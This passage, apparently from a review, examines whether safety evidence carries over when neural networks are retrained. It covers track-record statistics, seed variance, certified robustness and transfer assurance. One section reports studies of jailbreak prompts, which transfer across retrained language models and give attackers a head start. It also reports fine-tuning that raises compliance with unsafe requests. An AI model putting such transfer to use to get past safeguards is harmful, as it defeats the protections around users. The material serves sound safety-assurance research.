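If the assessor states one level for t and one for R, a spotless record perversely raises the conservative doubt, whatever numbers the assessor chooses. In one example, ten flawless systems raise it from 5 per cent to 5.7 per cent. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out a process that makes perfect systems slightly less than the 90 per cent of the time that the developer wants to claim, and whose other systems are so reliable that they pass every test. A run of successes makes this process look more and more likely.

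Useful answers require more from the assessor, who must give two levels for t, one for R, and a ceiling that R certainly doesn't exceed. If the ceiling is 0.0095, ten systems reduce the doubt about 0.9 from 5 per cent to 2.1 per cent, and fifty reduce it to 0.05 per cent. If the ceiling is 0.06, ten systems reduce the doubt only to 3.5 per cent, and if the ceiling is 0.0999, the doubt rises to 5.2 per cent.

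In the paper's example, a nuclear operator and a regulator negotiate over these numbers, with fifty flawless past products as evidence. The operator starts with a doubt of 5 per cent and the more cautious regulator with 10. If they nearly agree on the ceiling for R, at 0.0095 and 0.0098, their doubts fall to about 0.05 and 0.12 per cent. If the regulator thinks R could be as high as 0.098, the regulator's doubt rises to 11 per cent. Even with fifty products, far more than most developers have, the outcome depends on an opinion about faults that testing missed.

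It is hard to see what evidence could support an opinion of that sort. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) examines what an assessor can learn from a single system's own record. In one example, the assessor starts with a 50 per cent belief that the system is perfect and a 1 per cent belief that it fails more than once in a thousand demands. After an unlimited number of demands without failure, the conservative belief in perfection rises only to 50.5 per cent, because the system might instead have a failure probability too small to show. The same limit applies to every past product in a track record. Strigini and Povyakalo likewise argue that a developer can show that earlier products passed much scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble, but not that they were free of faults.

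### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached a pessimistic conclusion about track records 25 years earlier, with a simpler argument. They considered requirements such as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. That limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for a single critical system would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

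They first considered an assessor who has no prior opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A prior belief that the system is reliable can replace some of the testing, but it has to be very strong. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand has to start out believing that the chance is already 46 per cent.

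A developer's record is one of the few things that could justify such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what an assessor should believe about a method that has always succeeded, where success means that the product really was as reliable as required. If the assessor starts out ignorant and the method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

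(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After one success, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is 67 per cent. After ten it is 92 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes. These figures are probably too generous, because they count each past product as a known success, and for the reasons just given, testing could not have established that those products were so reliable. The authors also warn that the products may not be alike. They say software has no convincing measure of similarity, so there is no good way to judge how closely building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system.

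A good process record gives the assessor a better prior, and a long test of the new product then improves on it, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic gain from combining the two. They mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

A defender of track records can fairly answer that few neural networks need to meet an aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini allow "modest claims" based on a good method. They also recommend designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach by assuming that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 demands on average, whatever the developer's reputation. If a doctor reviews every result from a screening network,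 a good record and a few thousand representative test cases might together be enough.

### Perfection and neural networks

The 2018 model fits a small shutdown program much better than a network that interprets images. Zhao and colleagues associate perfection with designs simple enough that their developers had a chance of getting everything right. A perception network is not that simple, and if its Bayes error is above zero, no amount of care could make it perfect. For such a network, t is practically zero, so everything good that the process produces counts towards R, and there is no basis for a claim about the probability of perfection.

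A single failure also brings the probability of perfection to zero, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out. They consider this an advantage, because people do take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails. But developers expect a perception network to make mistakes from its first day.

One way to rescue the argument is to apply it to a different component. Self-driving vehicles usually have a separate safety subsystem, for instance one that brings the vehicle to a stop, and it may not need machine learning at all. Zhao and colleagues build on a 2012 result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby about systems with two channels, A and B, in which either channel can prevent the accident. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is at most

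(probability that A fails on a demand) × (probability that B is imperfect)

This requires that, once both probabilities are known, a failure of A on some demand has no bearing on whether B is imperfect. Suppose tests of the network, as channel A, support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 5 per cent doubt. Suppose also that the two-point calculation, applied to the developer's ten earlier stopping subsystems, puts the probability that the new one, channel B, is imperfect below 0.1 with 2.05 per cent doubt. Multiplying the two bounds and adding the doubts gives a failure probability for the pair below 1 in 10,000, with about 7 per cent doubt. The track record is useful here, but only as evidence about the stopping subsystem, since the evidence about the network came from testing it.

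In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) replace "perfect" with "good enough" for self-driving cars. They assume that no car can have less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of a fatal accident per mile, since tyres and engines fail too. Before any road testing, the assessor states a confidence c that the car meets an ambitious goal g. They would base a starting value for c on the fraction of similar past systems, with similar verification, that turned out to be free of safety faults. A developer's track record would enter the calculation through this starting value.

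If the car then drives without a fatality, the number of miles needed for confidence C that its fatality rate is below p comes to about

n ≈ ln[C(1 − c) / ((1 − C)c)] / (p − g)

The paper sets p to the rate for American drivers in 2013, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, g to a hundredth of that, and C to 95 per cent. A standard calculation that ignores prior knowledge requires 275 million miles. The formula requires 69 million if c is 90 per cent and 476 million if c is 10 per cent. The two methods require the same mileage when c is about 50 per cent. Under this method, a track record therefore reduces testing only if it persuades the assessor that the new car more probably meets the goal than not. The goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and only a remarkable track record would support even odds of meeting it. The paper's example of how someone might reach 90 per cent relies on simple,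 separately verified safety channels, not on the success of earlier networks.

Ruling out perfection has another drawback. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the usual assumption that each mile or demand is independent of the last. If the assessor has some doubt about independence and has also ruled out perfection, a spotless record eventually *lowers* the conservative confidence in the system. A good but imperfect system should fail eventually, so as the run of successes grows, explanations other than reliability become more plausible, such as easy inputs or a faulty failure detector. A few failures can help because they show that the system doesn't simply repeat its last outcome. If a developer reports that its perception networks have never had an incident, an assessor should therefore ask how an incident would have been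 detected.

### What counts as the same process

Zhao and colleagues' 2018 model requires all the past systems and the new one to be independent draws from a single distribution. The mathematics does not test this assumption, so Zhao and colleagues say that people have to argue for it informally. They would find the argument convincing for one company's product line, developed by the same team with the same tools and checks, and even the same way of setting budgets and deadlines. They trust wider definitions less, such as all software of a certain size that various companies have written to a certain standard, because a little more investigation would probably reveal systematic differences.

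Few AI developers could meet the narrow definition for long. Between one network and the next they typically add data, change the settings or hire new people, and any of these may change f. The model can't represent a process that is only mostly the same, so an assessor has to treat an earlier system either as a full member of the population or as irrelevant. Later Bayesian work on replacing one system with another lets the assessor state a degree of confidence that the new one is no worse. A smaller, practical problem is that the calculation uses one value of n for every past system. If nine networks have handled a million cases each and the tenth only 5,000, the assessor must either count 5,000 for all ten or leave the tenth out.

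The narrow definition also keeps k small. Zhao and colleagues doubt that many companies will have fifty comparable products, and even ten seems optimistic for AI developers. They suggest that a single product installed at many similar sites could supply a larger k, with each site as one draw. For example, a neural network running unchanged in fifty clinics would qualify. Its record there would support a claim about a fifty-first clinic, but would add little to the case for a retrained network, because all fifty clinics use the same single draw from the training process.

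Selection can weaken the argument more than any of this. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the past products are a true random sample or whether someone has, perhaps unintentionally, chosen them for a reason connected with their reliability. In the two-point example, suppose the ten flawless systems are what remains of eleven, and the developer withdrew the other one after it failed. Including the failed system multiplies L(t) by roughly 1 − t, which is 0.1 at t = 0.9 but only 0.01 at t = 0.99. With the prior probabilities unchanged, the doubt that t reaches 0.9 rises from 5 per cent to 15 per cent, whereas the ten successes alone would have reduced it to 2.05 per cent. An assessor who searched again for the worst prior would get a much higher figure.

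It is sometimes fair to leave a failed eleventh system out of the developer's record. If every network must pass the same trials before release, and the new one has passed them, then the trials are part of the process and a system that failed them doesn't belong in the sample. If the eleventh system was released and failed in service, it has to count. An assessor therefore needs the full list of what the developer built and released, including anything it later withdrew or renamed. A developer who wants credit for its record has an incentive to leave systems off that list.

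Neural networks suit the model better than ordinary software in one respect, because their development can be repeated. Nobody can rerun a team of programmers, so drawing a program at random is only a metaphor for what they do. A developer who trains a network can hold the code, data and settings fixed, change the random seed, and get something very close to an independent draw from one distribution. For small networks, k then no longer depends on how many products the company happens to have built. Coakley and Gundersen used 100 seeds per experiment, twice the fifty products that Zhao and colleagues thought unrealistic.

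These copies have test results but no years of service, and the table shows that short records provide little evidence about rare faults. The copies also share their training data. If that data contains no pictures of people in wheelchairs, all hundred copies may fail to detect wheelchair users, and a test set with the same gap wouldn't reveal the problem. But comparing the copies does show how much networks produced by the same process differ, which a developer with one proven network can't know.

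## The case for assuring every newly trained network afresh

When researchers train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the copies generally do about equally well on ordinary tests but can differ a great deal on unusual inputs. Supporters of fresh assurance argue from this difference that safety evidence applies only to one particular set of weights, because the architecture and training process do not determine how a network will behave in the situations that matter most for safety. They conclude that a retrained network is a new system and needs new evidence, however good the old network's record.

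### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that the developer has set aside for testing and that are of the same kind as the training data.

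One of their examples comes from epidemiology and doesn't involve a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long that person stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate this difference from the first weeks of case counts, but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of ten days fits the counts as well as 0.4 per day with five days, since both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the standard model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 15 per cent in the second. Fitting the early data more closely can't help a forecaster choose between them.

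This differs from the more familiar explanation that networks fail in use because their training data were misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Ink did predict cancer in the training data, so any network that learned those data well would tend to use it, and retraining with a new seed wouldn't help. When a process is underspecified, the data fit both a sound rule and an unsound one, and which one the network learns depends partly on chance.

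Researchers detect underspecification by retraining a network several times with a small change, usually a new seed, and checking that the copies score about the same on ordinary test data. They then give every copy a stress test, a set of inputs that probes one ability, such as coping with blurred photographs. If all the copies get worse by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share. If some perform much better than others, that ability depends on chance differences between training runs.

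They did this with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and 30 copies of a larger network called BiT. The BiT copies all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives the mean accuracy on each kind of image, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

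| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

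The table also gives some support to the argument from similarity. Seeds made little difference to how well the copies handled altered brightness. On pixelated images, the copies shared a fall from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent, which is far larger than the 2.4 points by which they typically differed. Testing one copy would have been enough to predict that the others would also do badly.

The medical cases are closer to real products. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' accuracy varied more than on the standard test set. Two of the copies estimated risk about equally well for all four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. If a clinic had used one of these two for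 years and then bought the other along with a camera of the fifth type, its experience would have been little help in predicting how the new copy and camera would work together.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing skin conditions seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was larger than chance would easily explain in only one type, which had 798 images. The researchers describe that result as exploratory.

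A third medical system predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three designs, and all had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between versions. In two networks that differed only in their seed, these changes reversed many decisions, but mostly at different points in the patients' records. Both networks had learned patterns in hospital routine, such as when doctors order tests, but one relied on them far more than the other.

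D'Amour and colleagues also trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. They concluded that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms". A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, so this conclusion is nearly the whole argument for assuring each new network afresh.

Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021), a group that included employees of GE, Canon and Philips, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in PET* that a developer can hardly tell in advance which of several identically trained networks will work in a new setting. They expected more diverse test data to reduce this problem but not eliminate it, and thought monitoring after release was even more important for neural networks than for conventional products. They also saw a drawback for industry, because if approval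 depends on the training data, retraining on new data invalidates it and the manufacturer has to apply again.

### Ten seeds and a proof

D'Amour and colleagues measured accuracy. Minh Le and Phuong Cao, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined a property that a computer can prove. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. A program called a verifier then took 100 test images. For each image x and each network f, it tried to prove that f gives the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

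|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

In other words, making each pixel lighter or darker by up to ε, in any combination, won't change the network's answer. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many such images to try. A network's certified robustness is the share of the 100 images for which the verifier succeeded within five minutes. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that they trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars with 84 per cent accuracy.

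Among the digit networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. The gap in certified robustness between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. Among the frost networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for robustness.

| Task | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between two halves of the images |
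|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

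The last column shows whether networks that did well on one half of the 100 images also did well on the other half. Le and Cao consider a high correlation fairly good news because a developer could then train several networks and keep the best, although they have other objections to choosing a network that way. But a high correlation weakens a similarity argument. If the networks had differed only through luck with the test images, their results on the two halves would have been unrelated. The correlations of 0.97 and above suggest that ten networks trained on digits, with practically the same accuracy, really did differ in robustness.

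The frost results are less convincing. With only 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, and only one of the six frost figures, 11.8, is much larger than that.

The study used one four-layer architecture and greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Le and Cao chose values of ε over which the share proved falls from high to low, where differences between networks are easiest to see. With a much smaller ε, nearly every network would pass. The property also concerns only whether the answer stays the same, so a network can be robustly wrong. And when the verifier finds no proof in five minutes, the network may still be robust. These points limit how far the numbers apply to a large commercial network, but the inference from "same architecture, same training, same accuracy" to "same robustness" still failed in a very simple case.

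The result also matters for the reference system, because if its robustness figure comes from a single training run, part of that figure may be luck that the next run won't repeat. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that announced improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

### Retrained language models

Proofs of this kind take a great deal of computing even for small networks, and the seed studies of language models measure behaviour instead. The largest of these studies concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. For each of 25 sets of training data, they took three models trained separately from scratch. They then gave two copies of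 each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

Researchers tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model, then correlated each prompt's success rates between models. Two models that shared a training run and differed only in the order of the safety examples had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Models trained separately on the same data were therefore hardly more alike in their weak points than models trained on different data.

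Copying the old training process more exactly may do little to strengthen a similarity argument. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one training run twice with the same seed. The average correlation between the three runs' models was 0.844, only slightly higher than with a new seed. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

Image networks are just as sensitive. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training began and changed nothing else. After a long training run, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for two networks trained from different seeds. A nearly identical training process therefore seems to give a developer almost no advantage over a merely similar one, unless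 the processes match exactly, in which case they produce the same network.

The *overall* rate at which jailbreaks succeeded depended more on the data. The choice of data accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models, the training run for 32 per cent and the order of the safety examples for 19 per cent, though the margins of error are wide. Even so, a single model's rate typically differed from the average for its data by about 3.4 points.

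These models are much smaller than today's leading ones. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average success rate at 53 per cent, while an audit suggested 28 per cent. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models from the same run were again more alike than models from separate runs.

Fine-tuning can also give different results with different seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned language models with one and seven billion parameters on harmless instructions, five times each, changing only the seed. They then tested the models with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73 per cent of them after training with one seed and 82 per cent with another, though some of the gap came from randomness in how models generate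 answers. Fine-tuning increased compliance substantially in every case. A developer who had fine-tuned a model only once would have known the direction of the effect, but could have greatly misjudged its size.

### Averages and rare failures

Jordan's study is also the best argument on the other side, because its main finding is that most of the variation in ordinary accuracy isn't real. People who quote the variation between seeds cite the study less often than they should.

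Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Their average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, because they had been lucky with the particular images in the first.

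To estimate how much the copies really differ, Jordan subtracts the variation that luck would produce:

true variance ≈ observed variance − variance expected if errors on different images are independent

In this experiment, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and the expected standard deviation was 0.145. Jordan estimates that the true figure is 0.033 points, and 0.034 for 1,000 copies of a larger network trained on ImageNet. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues use for a network's failure probability, this means the estimation error hardly changes from one seed to the next. These results are good evidence for a developer who claims only that a retrained network will have about the same average accuracy in the same conditions.

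Jordan reports two exceptions, unstable training and a change in the inputs. Training was unstable when Jordan fine-tuned a large version of BERT, and the true standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version. On three sets of images that differed from the training data, such as sketches of the same objects, the true standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.26 points, at least five times the figure for ordinary photographs. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness, and the results from their own digit networks support that doubt.

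Even without these exceptions, an average leaves out which inputs the network gets wrong. Jordan's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a fraction pᵢ of copies gets image i wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of a copy's score on n images is

(1/n²) × the sum, over all images, of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Setting this equal to the square of 0.145 points, with n = 10,000, gives an average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of about 2.1 per cent. That is the probability that a given copy is wrong about a random image and a second copy is right. Each copy is wrong about 5.6 per cent of images, so the second copy gets roughly 38 per cent of the first copy's errors right and the other 62 per cent wrong.

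A retrained network can thus keep its predecessor's error rate while making more than a third of its errors on inputs the old network got right. This may not matter to a company that sorts holiday photographs, but it matters a great deal to a hospital whose doctors have learned over two years which kinds of image the old network tends to misread, and check those with special care.

Very rare failures are even harder to detect in an average. A standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, or about 3 in 10,000, is small compared with an error rate of 5.6 per cent, but it is larger than the failure probability of 1 in 10,000 that an assessor might allow for a safety function.

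Suppose that one in every 5,000 images given to a railway's obstacle detector shows a person lying on the track. Suppose also that half of all training runs produce a network that misses every such person, and half produce one that misses none. The average error rate would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.01 percentage points, well below the variation that Jordan found. Two networks could have almost the same average error rate even though one would be unusable.

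In fairness to Jordan, the experiment found almost no groups of images that networks tended to get right or wrong together. Of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed noticeably from independence. But a group as rare as the people on the track would make up only about two of the 10,000 images, so this check could easily miss it. There is a hint of such groups among unusual images, where copies that did well on sketches also tended, weakly, to do well on another collection that contains many sketch-like pictures.

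### Faults that carry over

The old network's faults are a fairly good guide to the new one's, even after retraining. Chang and colleagues looked at prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten. Against a model from a separate run on the same data, 60.9 per cent of them were just as reliable. Changing the data as well reduced this only to 58.7 per cent. An attacker who has practised on the old system therefore has a useful head start against its replacement.

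The details of a weakness carry over less well than the weakness itself. The same type of attack worked best on both models in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs, so a developer who defends the new model mainly against the old one's worst attack will often prepare for the wrong attack. D'Amour and colleagues describe a more extreme case in a mathematical model of a simple network. They could design a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error but barely affected another, equally accurate network. Such a fault is specific to one set of weights, whereas the reliance on ink marks came from the data, so the next network would probably learn it too.

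Language models often share faults even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. On this second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8.

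More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

Shared failures can defeat a plan to use several models as a safeguard. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That figure rests on only 17 problems, however, and failures shared by every model almost disappeared on one multiple-choice test.

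It is less clear that similar architecture causes shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that models of the same family did not share errors noticeably more than others. It lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of shared error. If similar training text is the cause, a developer can't remove an inherited fault just by changing the architecture. It would also be sensible to study the known faults of competitors' systems, which may have learned from much the same text.

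Shared faults can also distort the testing of the new network. Kim and colleagues used some language models to grade others, without giving the graders the correct answers. The graders marked shared mistakes as correct, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly ones from the same company. A developer who uses the proven system to check its successor's answers can expect the same problem, and would need an independent source of correct answers.

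### Known faults and clean records

The old network's successes are evidence about the new one, as its faults are, but they are usually much weaker evidence, and Jordan's photographs show how much weaker. The case for fresh assurance can therefore give more weight to the faults without being inconsistent.

Without knowing the old network's answer, an assessor would put the new network's chance of getting a given image wrong at 5.6 per cent. That chance rises to about 62 per cent if the old network got the image wrong, and falls to about 2.2 per cent if it got the image right. A failure by the old network therefore multiplies the chance by eleven, while a success divides it by only two and a half. This is because errors are rare. The assessor already expected the old network to get most images right, so one more correct answer changes the estimate little. An error is unexpected, and suggests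 that something about the image, the data or the architecture causes trouble for both networks.

The old network's clean record and its known faults also have to meet different standards as evidence. To support a safety claim, a developer has to show that dangerous faults are very unlikely across all conditions of use. A clean record covers only the conditions that the old network met, and it may have depended partly on that network's particular weights. A known fault justifies a test of the new network if it has a reasonable chance of recurring. A 60 per cent chance is ample, and 5 per cent is enough for a serious fault. The test also usually takes little effort, because the developer already knows what input to try. The old network's record doesn't provide such inputs for faults that it didn't have.

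These figures assume that the developer has done nothing about the fault. Developers often retrain a network to remove a fault, perhaps by adding examples of the images it got wrong, and the fault should then be less likely to recur. The test is still needed because it is the only way to find out whether the retraining worked.

A developer who accepts the case for fresh assurance should still keep the old system's incident reports, failed tests and known attacks, and try all of them on the new network. Passing them all would not be enough, because D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's result on one stress test was often a poor guide to its result on another. Each safety requirement therefore needs its own test. They advise designing these tests around the particular application, which takes people who know it well enough to anticipate changes such as a new type of camera.

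The demand for fresh evidence is most burdensome, and least convincing, when a developer keeps most of the old weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, repeating the safety training on the same underlying model produced nearly the same weak points (correlation 0.984). A developer who repeats only that last stage therefore has a far better similarity argument than one who starts from scratch. Even then, a quarter of the prompts that reliably got past one model did not reliably get past the other, though sampling noise may explain some of that.

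## The case for re-assuring only what a change affects

If a developer has to repeat the whole safety assessment after every retraining, some useful updates will arrive late or never. A speech recogniser that misunderstands children might stay in service for years because fixing it would require a complete new safety case. Picardi and colleagues describe full reassessment as current practice and want the work to be more proportionate to the size of the change. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that re-certifying military systems from scratch after every patch is too slow for weekly updates.

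Supporters of partial re-assurance also need a way to tell what a change has left intact, because the cost of an assessment doesn't make it safe to skip. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system when its body, physical powers or core behaviour changes. A retrained network is hard to classify this way because its core behaviour may have changed unintentionally, even though its role and equipment may be unchanged.

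### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues call their proposal transfer assurance. It has three stages.

In the first, the developer builds the network and its safety case using AMLAS, the York method whose argument patterns Hawkins and colleagues published. The developer then searches the safety case for assumptions that could stop being true, and builds monitors to detect when they do. For example, if the safety case states that a speech recogniser was trained on adult voices, a monitor should detect children's voices.

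Another of their examples is a network that classifies objects with an accuracy of 0.87 and encounters a certain dangerous object about once every 10 hours, so it misclassifies one every 77 hours on average. If the system moves somewhere with twice as many of these objects, it misclassifies one every 38 hours, although its accuracy has not changed. A monitor that counts the network's own classifications could detect the shift.

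Monitors for images are hard to build because changes in such complex inputs are difficult to detect and nobody is there to supply the right answer. Picardi and colleagues suggest using other knowledge instead. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the detection is probably wrong. Similarly, a pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames is a sign of a sensing fault.

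The second stage, change analysis, begins when a monitor raises an alarm or the developer wants to improve the network. People work out how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it requires understanding why each monitor exists. The analysts may restrict the system's use instead of retraining the network, for instance by limiting the speech recogniser to adults.

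If the developer chooses retraining, they plan it so that less of the safety case needs new evidence. They might freeze the weights in most of the network's layers and train only the rest. In the third stage, the developer retrains the network, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS, and updates the monitors to match the new safety case.

### The six AMLAS stages after retraining

How much a developer could save depends on which AMLAS activities retraining affects. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through all six stages for a network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. The table divides those activities for a retrained version with the same architecture but new data and entirely new weights. The division is inferred from what each activity produces, since Picardi and colleagues don't provide one.

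| AMLAS stage | What could stand | What needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector's role, its hazards, and requirements such as finding stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Anything that the reason for retraining has changed, such as the country of use |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on performance, and the list of conditions (rain, fog, glare) in which they apply | Limits for any new condition |
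| 3. Data | Checks on the labels of old images | Checks on new images, and on whether the combined set covers every sign and condition |
| 4. Learning | Reasons for choosing the architecture | The training log, the choice between candidate networks, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The test plan, and test images that played no part in development | Every test result and every proof |
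| 6. Deployment | Checks on the onboard computer, if it is unchanged | Integration tests, and monitors tied to the old network or old assumptions |

Little of the evidence from stages 4 and 5 can be reused, because most of it concerns one particular set of weights. Even the old test images may be less useful, since Paterson and colleagues require developers to keep verification data separate from development. If the developer retrained the network to correct mistakes that those images exposed, the images have influenced development, and a good score on them is weaker evidence than it was the first time.

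Deployment can change a network too. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a compressed version with less precise weights, so the developer reruns the verification tests on the car's hardware. New weights would have new rounding errors that the old results would not cover.

With the speech recogniser, the conditions of use can change as well. Suppose the monitor flags children's voices, and the developer adds recordings of children and retrains. In the scoping stage, the developer has to consider what children might ask for and how a misunderstanding could hurt them. The requirements need an error limit for children, and the new recordings need accurate transcripts, although the adult transcripts are as good as before. The developer then has to test the network on both children and adults, because the retrained network may do worse on some adult voices that the old one understood.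 The developer also has to replace the old monitor, since it would raise an alarm at every child.

For a network trained from scratch, nearly all the saving is therefore in the first three stages, but this can still save a lot of work. When researchers applied AMLAS to a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients, the first two stages were a significant challenge and needed clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together, according to Paterson and colleagues. Labelling road signs is also mostly manual.

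Even the first stage may need revision once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system whose deployment revealed a hazard that its designers had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A developer who reused the old hazard analysis unchanged in the next safety case would have repeated the omission.

### What is still missing

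Picardi and colleagues list a gap in each stage of their method. For monitors, the large number of possible combinations of conditions makes it hard to identify which ones matter. For change analysis, no guidance exists on whether to gather new data, label existing data more finely or restrict the system's use. For redevelopment, they had no strategy for partly assuring a network that learns in increments. This last gap is the most serious, because the method is meant to partly assure such networks.

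No trial of the full method seems to have appeared since. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues, including all four people who developed transfer assurance, still described the framework for assuring networks throughout their life cycles as ongoing work. Similarly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats principled rules for updating evidence as a research task, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems.

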